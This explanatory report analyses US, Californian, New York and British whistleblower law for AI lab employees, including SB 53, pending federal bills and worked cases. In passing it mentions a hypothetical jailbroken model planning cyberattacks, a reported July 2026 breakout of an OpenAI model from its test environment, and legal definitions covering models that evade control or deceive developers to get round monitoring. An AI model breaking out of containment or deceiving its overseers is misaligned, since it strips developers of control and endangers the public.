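# Do AI lab employees know which safety concerns they may legally disclose?

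## What does it mean to know what one may disclose?

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their employees run safety tests and read the results, often before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. What these employees may legally disclose depends on whistleblower statutes, which forbid employers from punishing employees for certain reports, and on the contracts and company policies that employees accept when they join or leave. These rules overlap and differ between states and countries, and several have changed since 2024. Few researchers have tried to measure whether lab employees know them.

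*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show how uncertain it can be whether an AI company has broken any law. A researcher testing a new model before release finds that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards), it will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Her company, under pressure from rivals, adds safeguards that the staff think are easy to get around and publicly misstates the test results.

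An AI lab employee with a safety concern could tell her manager, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a reporter. Whether the company may legally punish her depends on who she is, what her information is about, whom she tells, and which law and contract govern her job.

Whether the law protects a disclosure depends heavily on who receives it. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, protects employees who report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. That list does not include outside evaluators or reporters. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings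 raise awkward questions*, quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, who knew of no law that protects such a disclosure.

Subject matter can defeat her even with the right listener. Section 1102.5 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation, and a dangerous act may violate neither. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the work of a group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. (SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025, has since made some false safety statements unlawful and extended protection to some reports of danger alone.)

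Her protection also depends on whether she is an employee and where she works. If she were a contractor, the general California statute would not cover her, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that labs often use contractors for this sort of testing. An Illinois statute protects any employee who in good faith discloses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, so a report that is unprotected in California because no law was broken could be protected there.

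### Forbidden, permitted, protected

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids an employee from sharing the employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even if it relies only on public facts. Vested equity is company shares or similar interests that an employee has already earned, which can be worth millions of dollars at a successful lab. A single document can involve all three. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's departing staff stood to lose their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

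A trade secret is narrower than confidential information. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, sets three conditions. The information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must derive independent economic value from being secret. The skills an employee develops on the job do not count. A training method would often meet these conditions. A memo recording that managers overruled the safety team is surely confidential, but it is harder to see what a competitor would pay for it. The difference matters because section 1102.5 does not protect employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

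Retaliation is harm, such as dismissal, that an employer imposes because someone raised a concern. OSHA's *Retaliation*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency, includes any action that would dissuade a reasonable employee from speaking up, such as exclusion from important meetings, ostracism and false accusations of poor performance. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it.

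A disclosure can be forbidden, protected, or permitted but unprotected. An engineer who gives a competitor the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) breaches her contract and trade secret law, and risks a lawsuit or prosecution. An employee who tells a state agency about conduct she reasonably believes to be illegal is protected. A disclosure is permitted but unprotected when an employee may legally make it but the law may not protect her from being fired for it. For example, no contract stops the researcher from telling her manager that a legal release is dangerous, but section 1102.5 gives her no remedy if the manager fires her for it. Judge-made law might help, since courts commonly bar dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but LawAI warns that even with a lawyer, an employee will often struggle to predict whether it applies.

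An NDA may also forbid a report that a statute protects, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not by itself stop an employer from firing them, so employees whose disclosures are lawful under the act may still need another statute to protect their jobs.

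### Three kinds of knowledge and two errors

"Knowing your rights" can mean several things. An employee may know that a right exists, for instance that California bars retaliation for certain reports to the authorities. She may be able to judge whether that right covers her own concern. And she may expect her employer to respect it. An employee can easily have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

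All three appear in a finding from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company insiders and campaigns for stronger protections. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports from AIWI's interviews that many current and former insiders "don't know, understand, or trust" their companies' internal reporting systems. One insider lacked awareness, admitting to being "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and finding it uncomfortable to ask. Another expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", a distrust someone could hold even after reading the whole policy. The interviews are valuable because they come from inside the industry, but people who talk to a whistleblower charity are not a random sample of lab staff, and they were describing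 company channels more than the law.

Knowing the law is not always enough to judge whether a concern fits it. The researcher with the cyberattack results could know every word of section 1102.5 and still be unsure whether it covers her concern, because the law itself is uncertain. Bullock and Arnold think that an enterprising prosecutor might bring successful charges after a disaster, but that before one it is doubtful whether the company's conduct is illegal. The "reasonable cause" standard helps her somewhat, since she need not turn out to be right. She still has to decide what a reasonable person would believe about a novel and probabilistic risk, probably without showing the evidence to anyone who could advise her. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend that a government office for AI whistleblowers offer advice to people in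 this position.

In the same study, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and fear of it was a reason not to report in over 40% of cases. These whistleblowers were not AI lab employees, and since retaliation probably helps to make a case famous, the rate among less well-known whistleblowers could well be lower. Even so, an employee who expects retaliation after a report may be right to expect it, and is not necessarily misinformed about her rights.

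A survey that asks staff whether they have heard of a whistleblower law or policy measures only awareness. If staff who know of it say they would not use it, the cause could be doubt about whether their concern qualifies or distrust of the company. A posted notice can tell staff that a right exists, but someone who doubts that a particular concern qualifies needs a lawyer. Distrust will ease, if at all, because of how the company treats the next person who speaks up.

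An employee who misunderstands the law may stay silent when it would have protected her, or speak when it would not. Broad NDAs make the first error more likely. LawAI argues that an agreement can deter a whistleblower even when a court might refuse to enforce it, because she cannot know in advance what the court will do, and that companies can cause this unintentionally by drafting broadly to be safe. An employee can easily make the second error if she assumes that the law protects any disclosure in the public interest. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired may have made this error, or they may have understood the risk and accepted it. When Nolan wrote, they had not commented publicly and the public did not know exactly what they had shared, though Bloomberg had reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

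An employee who speaks without protection may be dismissed and end up in the news, while silence leaves almost no record. Beri and Baker concede that their sample contains only people who did report and whose reports had some effect. Counting known cases will therefore make rash speech look like the more common mistake, whether or not it is. Half of the whistleblowers in the sample made their first report inside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last one to an external party. External parties include regulators, and reports to them can be protected. But if a Californian's manager and then an agency fail to answer her concern, the next step outward is to a private group or a newspaper, and the state's protection doesn't cover that.

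Some employees stay silent even though they understand the law correctly. For example, an employee may know that a statute covers her but say nothing because she expects to be passed over for promotion if she speaks up.

### The Right to Warn letter

These problems reached a wide public on June 4, 2024, through an open letter from thirteen current and former lab employees. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) called on AI companies to let their people speak about risk. The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements had begun a few weeks earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign one, and AIWI treats his resignation from OpenAI that April as the start of the chain of events.

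Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of them still working at a lab. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the text.

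The letter argued that AI companies held a great deal of non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the risks were, but had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, it said, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. It also argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focused on "illegal activity", while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

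That was a fair description of California's general statute, but it was less true of New York and of federal government employees, whose whistleblower act covers substantial and specific dangers to the public.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
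2. to set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may also raise concerns with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property;
4. not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

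In the fourth and boldest request, the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but held that they should remain free to go to the public until then. The request also relies on the distinction between confidential information and trade secrets. Samuel (2024), in *OpenAI insiders are demanding a “right to warn” the public*, explained that the signatories did not claim a right to disclose intellectual property.

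OpenAI's spokesperson told Samuel that employees could already raise their views in forums such as leadership office hours and question-and-answer sessions with the board. Those forums address complaints about being unheard inside the company, but the letter was largely about regulators and the public. A more serious objection is that a right to disclose outside the company could be too broad. LawAI, which favours stronger protection, warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain a rival's secrets by poaching its staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. As a compromise, it suggests protecting reports of serious danger when they go to a government office that can handle them securely.

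The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers even where the company has broken no law. That protection would cover disclosures to government officials and within the company, but Bullock and Arnold note that it would probably not extend to disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. In August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still urging Congress to pass and improve such protections in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

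## What may employees in the United States disclose, and to whom?

Congress has written whistleblower law one industry at a time, often after a scandal, and has not yet done so for AI. A private-sector employee has no federal protection by default, as LawAI explains. Railway workers have their own statute, as do people who process, pack or transport food. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, point out that the railway law protects a worker who in good faith reports a "hazardous safety or security condition", even if nobody has broken a rule. An engineer who reports a hazardous AI model has to rely on laws that legislators wrote mostly for other industries.

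### Federal law

Securities law applies to AI companies because they have investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud and some related offences to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists reinstatement, damages and back pay with interest among the Act's remedies. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report breaches of securities law, whether or not the company is publicly traded, and entitles them to double back pay.

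In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's rule against retaliation protects only employees who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had told senior managers about possible securities violations but had not told the SEC, and the company dismissed him soon afterwards. The ruling is awkward for employees because companies usually ask them to raise problems internally first. After an internal report, employees of Meta, which is publicly listed, or Google DeepMind, whose parent company Alphabet is too, could still rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, but employees of a privately held lab might not be protected by either law.

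Both statutes help only if the safety problem is also a securities problem. If the researcher in the cyberattack example knows that her company gave investors the false test results, she may have a violation to report to the SEC. If the company told investors the truth and released the model anyway, she has only a safety danger to report, which the SEC does not police.

A separate federal statute may also protect some lab employees. It covers employees of federal contractors who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a member of Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. San Francisco Public Press notes that the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It is unclear whether the statute would cover a danger unrelated to the government's contract, so an employee would be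 unwise to rely on it without asking a lawyer.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for confidential reports to officials covers only reports of suspected violations of law. An employee may make such a report directly or indirectly, for instance through her lawyer. But if she sends the government a secret training method because it produces dangerous models, and she suspects no violation of law, the immunity does not apply and she would have to look to state law for protection.

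### California's general statute after SB 53

Until 2026 section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers only reports of lawbreaking, offered little to someone worried about a frontier model, since few laws told companies how to handle one. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, has supplied some. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are large frontier developers and have extra duties. LawAI describes the main requirements:

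- A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must follow it.
- A frontier developer must publish a report on a new or substantially changed model before deploying it.
- A frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours when the incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone.
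- A large frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or about how it manages them.

An employee who reasonably believes that her company has broken one of these rules can report it under section 1102.5, whatever her job is. This may be SB 53's most useful effect for whistleblowers, although it comes from combining the law's transparency rules with that older statute. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy usually broke no law. A large frontier developer that does so now is breaking the law, and a salesperson who finds out may report it to the Attorney General.

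In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is out of date. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, but by December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have very probably all trained a model above SB 53's computing threshold. All five probably also exceed the law's revenue threshold for large developers, $500 million a year. The first four are, or belong to, companies that take in far more than that, and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, which for xAI include the social network X. In late 2025 San Francisco Public Press already described Anthropic as subject to the law. An employee who can't find out how much computing power her employer used can check whether it has published a framework under SB 53. If it has, it probably regards itself as a large frontier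 developer.

The cyberattack researcher is therefore better off than she would have been in 2025, but still isn't secure. Her company publicly misstated its test results, and if those results concerned a catastrophic risk, the misstatement was unlawful and she may report it. But the damage she fears runs to tens of millions of dollars, and SB 53's threshold for property damage is $1 billion. The company's lawyers could argue that it never made a false statement about a catastrophic risk, because the risk wasn't catastrophic. She would then do better to look for a breach of the company's published framework.

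### The extra protection for covered employees

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law. The section (reproduced on FindLaw) protects only covered employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals either a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

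Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) gives the statutory definition of that last term. The risk must be foreseeable and material. A frontier developer's model must stand to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and all of this harm must come from one incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

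1. giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

Each element excludes something a reasonable person might call catastrophic. LawAI points out that a cyberattack of any size falls outside the definition if a human directs the model to carry it out. So does a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate accidents at different times. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

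In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the breakout and warned the government. Evading the developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct listed in section 1107.1, so she would have met that requirement. But she would also have needed reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from the breakout. The law therefore might not have protected her even if she had accurately predicted a serious security failure.

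A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The statute does not define "federal authority", and both LawAI and Luskin doubt that it includes members of Congress. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, though California's is the natural reading in a California statute. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is not among the listed recipients for reports of danger. An employee may still report a breach of law to it, because section 1102.5 covers such reports to government agencies.

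Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

An employee may use this channel if she believes in "good faith" that there is a danger or a breach, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for the belief. Good faith requires honesty, while reasonable cause also requires grounds that would persuade a sensible person in her position. LawAI points out that an employee with an honest but thinly supported worry may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if her employer identifies and punishes her. The law does not expressly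 forbid a company to look for the author of an anonymous report, and she may be easy to identify if only a small safety team has access to the channel.

If a covered employee suffers retaliation, the rules of proof favour her. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case runs, and it must consider the effect on other employees who might otherwise be afraid to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, she can recover her lawyers' fees.

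The government's penalty is small. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The maximum for SB 53's other violations is $1 million. LawAI thinks whistleblowers' lawsuits could still deter companies, since whistleblowers could win damages. Luskin is less confident, because the section does not specify back pay or compensation and permits arbitration agreements, which keep disputes out of court.

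### Who is a covered employee?

The statute defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". To know whether she fits, an employee has to know what those incidents are, and there are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and death, injury or loss of property follows.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
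- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

According to LawAI, a broad reading would cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, because guarding the model weights addresses the risk of theft. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

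An employee's job title does not settle whether the statute covers her. An engineer who maintains the logs of what a model does might be addressing the risk of deception, or might only be running infrastructure. The word "responsible" adds to the doubt, because it could refer to an employee's formal duties or to the work she does in practice. The company's view is not decisive either. It must notify covered employees of their rights, but an employee it does not notify can still be covered.

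A covered employee also may not be protected when she reports the risk she works on. A security engineer may be covered because she protects the model weights from theft. If she warns that thieves could get in and cause $20 million in losses, her warning describes a possible critical safety incident but not a catastrophic risk. Section 1107.1 would protect it only if it also revealed a breach of SB 53.

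Coverage under SB 53 matters less for a report of a breach of law, because section 1102.5 protects every employee. But a covered employee whose evidence includes secret technical details is better protected, because section 1107.1 lacks the trade secret exception in section 1102.5. An employee who reports only a danger and turns out not to be covered has no protection under SB 53.

### Did late amendments hollow out SB 53?

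State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called its protection for reports of lawful but unsafe practices "a very bold new step in whistleblower protections". San Francisco Public Press disputed that this was new, because laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways had protected such reports for years and covered contractors too. By its account, early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the law passed, limited the protection to covered employees. Wiener later said he could not recall the details of the changes, and his office would not name the people involved.

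Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. AI companies had warned about insiders revealing proprietary information, and he feared that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly against their employers. That worry is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but section 1107.1 protects only disclosures to officials and inside the company. The bill also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. A contractor who tells the Attorney General about a dangerous model seems unlikely to put a trade secret at much greater risk than an employee who does the same.

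Under section 1107.1, covered employees may report a danger before anyone is hurt. San Francisco Public Press reported that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, employees had protection only once a safety problem had already caused injury or death, and Luskin makes a similar complaint, but the text does not support this. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve harm that has already happened, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

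Some changes to the bill favoured employees. According to LawAI's account, an earlier version set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, which the final law lowers to more than 50. The earlier version protected reports of false or misleading statements about how a company managed critical risks, while the final law protects reports of any breach of the new transparency rules. The late amendments greatly narrowed who is protected, mainly by excluding contractors, but had much less effect on what an employee may report. The law still meaningfully extends protection for a lab's safety staff.

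Luskin objects that the law demands more than a good faith belief, which she considers a departure from standard whistleblower law. LawAI regards "reasonable cause to believe" as friendly to whistleblowers and notes that California already used it. LawAI seems right about the phrase, but the test also depends on what the employee must have reasonable cause to believe. A covered employee at a lab has to judge how many people a model might kill in an incident that has never happened, whereas a nurse who reports dirty instruments is judging something she has seen.

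### New York's broader standard

New York's requirements are much less strict. Its general whistleblower statute protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no casualty threshold or list of technologies, and LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. It also covers contractors. Like California's law, it protects reports to supervisors and public bodies but not to the press. Employees must usually try to notify their employer before reporting to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger.

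Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025, and its duties are due to apply from January 1, 2027. San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI and a political group funded by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied to align the act with SB 53. The state will rely on its existing whistleblower statute to protect lab employees. They are probably better off for it, because that statute already covers everyone, and a copy of section 1107.1 would have added a narrow rule for safety staff.

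Legal protection therefore depends heavily on an employee's location. Two engineers at the same lab who work on the same model could send the same warning to the authorities, one from San Francisco and one from Manhattan, and only the one in Manhattan might be protected.

### What Congress is considering

A federal law could remove that difference, but none was in force in early December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Its official record lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that it was sent to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it there in July 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

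In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the defence bill that Congress treats as essential and passes every year. That month the Senate ordered other amendments to the bill "to lie on the table", which means that they were on file and senators could call them up later (Congressional Record, 2026). In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version that the whole House had passed with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet voted on its text or on amendment 6115. To become law, the amendment would have to be in the final version that both houses agree on.

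Both texts would apply the "substantial and specific" danger standard to national security as well as to public health and safety. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet that standard. But in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be, and a speculative worry about a future model could fail on likelihood and timing. Sayidali and colleagues credit amendment 6115 with extending protection to contractors, while Luskin reads Grassley's original bill as already covering them.

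The third proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Section 113 would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or someone with authority inside the company. Its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive them. The main prohibition covers reports of violations of federal law related to AI and "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal employees. One of those paragraphs contains the danger standard, but section 113 itself doesn't use the word "danger", so an engineer checking whether she could report one could miss the standard unless she followed the reference, as a lawyer would.

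The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It exempts state laws of general application, so California could still enforce section 1102.5, but probably not much of SB 53. It is arguable whether the bar would cover section 1107.1, since that section regulates how companies treat employees. The draft could therefore give California's covered employees a better federal standard but take away their anonymous channel.

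In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Obernolte, 2026), promises audits, incident reports and a uniform national standard but does not mention whistleblowers. A third-party summary, PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, lists no whistleblower protection either. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*), but LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending that month. Congress could therefore override state transparency rules for AI companies without passing the whistleblower protection included in the original draft.

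### Five cases

The table applies these rules to five disclosures. The answers assume that the employer is a large frontier developer.

| Disclosure | California | New York | Under the federal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the Attorney General that the company has breached its published framework | Protected, if she has reasonable cause to believe it | Protected if the breach creates a serious danger, and more clearly once the RAISE Act applies | No change to the answer, though federal remedies might be available too |
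| The same researcher tells a journalist | Not protected | Not protected | No change, unless Congress adopts the amendment that AIWI proposes |
| A product engineer reports a fear that a model will cause 40 deaths | Probably not protected, unless she can also point to a breach of law | Protected, if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected under Grassley's bill and amendment 6115, and probably under the House draft |
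| A contractor who tests models reports a serious danger to an agency | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee | Protected | Protected |
| An employee tells a private outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | No change |

The researcher who goes to the Attorney General can rely on two California statutes, since her work almost certainly makes her a covered employee. If her evidence includes trade secrets, the federal immunity also applies, because she is reporting a suspected violation in confidence to a government official. Her main risk is misreading the framework. Frameworks often leave a company room for judgment, so a decision that looks to her like a breach may be allowed. She should be able to show which commitment she thinks the company broke.

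If she gives the same evidence to a journalist, she loses all of these protections. Neither California statute protects disclosure to the public, even when danger is imminent, and the trade secret immunity does not cover disclosure to reporters. None of the federal proposals would protect her either. AIWI (2026) has asked Congress to amend Grassley's bill to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Even with that amendment, a researcher who went to the press first would usually be protected only in an emergency.

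The product engineer's case depends partly on how many casualties she predicts. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 40 deaths alone fall short, while 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would meet the threshold. Few engineers could defend a forecast that precise. She would also have to show that she is a covered employee, which is doubtful if she builds products, and that the model would cause the deaths in one of the three ways the statute lists. Her best option in California is to look for a rule the company has broken. For example, if the company has publicly denied a risk that it found in its own tests, she may be able to report the false statement, provided that the risk was catastrophic as the statute defines it.

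California's Labor Code does not protect the contractor. LawAI suggests that someone who works full time for one lab on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee, but the court would decide this only after she had lost the work. If an outside testing firm employs her, she may have rights against that firm, but probably not against a lab that cancels the firm's contract. The trade secret immunity also covers people who aren't employees, so she could lawfully give a government official trade secrets about a suspected violation. She could still have no remedy if the lab never hired her again. New York's law already protects her, and all three federal proposals would probably do so nationally.

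The employee who talks to an outside evaluator may be the most likely of the five to misjudge her position. Labs hire evaluators to look for dangerous capabilities, so talking to one may feel like part of the job. If her company has authorised the conversation, she does not need whistleblower protection. If it has not, telling a private evaluator has the same legal status as telling a journalist. She could instead report her concern to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Because the center is a federal authority, her report would qualify for protection under section 1107.1, or under section 1102.5 if it concerned a breach of law. The House draft would require large developers to hire licensed private auditors, but section 113 does not list them among the people to whom an employee may safely report.

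## What changes for employees in Britain and the European Union?

British law protects some warnings about danger even when the employer has broken no law, and in limited circumstances it protects people who take those warnings to the press. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added these rules to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. They apply in every industry, so a lab employee in London does not need an AI-specific statute like SB 53, which a safety researcher in San Francisco does need. They also cover agency workers and many contractors.

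### What counts as a disclosure in Britain

A worker must first make a "qualifying disclosure" under the Act. This means she must disclose information and reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a kind of wrongdoing or harm on the Act's list. The list includes crimes, breaches of any legal obligation, damage to the environment, deliberate concealment of these things, and past, present or likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The Act sets no minimum number of casualties, and the worker does not have to identify a rule that anyone broke.

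The word "likely" could still be a problem for someone worried about a frontier model. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about the breach of a legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. An engineer might think there is a one in twenty chance that a model will cause deaths. She could argue that the Act's test is whether people are likely to be endangered, not whether they are likely to die, and that a one in twenty chance of death is a danger by any ordinary standard. That argument seems right, but it is hard to predict how a tribunal would treat a tiny chance of an enormous disaster.

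The employee also needs to report facts. The Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that a disclosure must be factual and specific enough to tend to show the problem. "This model is unsafe" might not meet that standard, while a message explaining which tests the model failed, and how, would be much stronger.

The Act covers problems in any country, whichever country's law governs them. A London employee can therefore make a qualifying disclosure about a model that her colleagues trained in California, or about a breach of SB 53. But a disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, which matters to anyone whose work involves official secrets.

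### Whom a British worker may tell

The Act asks for more as the information travels further from the employer:

- **Her employer.** She needs only a qualifying disclosure. Her motive does not matter here, because Parliament removed the requirement of good faith in 2013. She may also tell a lawyer while getting legal advice.
- **A prescribed person.** This is a regulator or other body that ministers have named to receive certain kinds of report. She must reasonably believe that the problem falls within its remit and that what she tells it is substantially true.
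- **Anyone else, including a journalist.** She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also have already told her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably expect retaliation if she does. If no prescribed person covers the problem, a reasonable belief that her employer would probably conceal or destroy the evidence will do instead.

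A worker who reveals an "exceptionally serious" failure can report it directly to an outsider without meeting those last preconditions, though she must still act reasonably and not for gain. The Act does not define "exceptionally serious", and the government guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* leaves it to tribunals and courts to decide case by case. A credible risk of mass casualties ought to qualify.

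To decide whether a wider disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received it, how serious the problem was and whether it was likely to continue. If the employee had already reported the problem, the tribunal also considers how the employer or regulator responded. An engineer who sent a short account of failed tests to a specialist reporter, after her managers had ignored it for a month, would have a far better case than one who posted the full test records online. Even the first engineer would not know for certain that the law protected her until a tribunal ruled, and by then she might have been out of work for a long time.

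### Which British authority covers frontier AI?

The government's list of prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, had no entry for AI when officials updated it in November 2025. The closest match for a concern about a dangerous model was probably the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, whose remit includes dangers to the public from work activities. Local authorities had a similar remit. Employees could report breaches of data protection law to the Information Commissioner, and concerns about the online services that Ofcom regulates to Ofcom. None of these bodies is an obvious place to send evidence that a model can plan a cyberattack.

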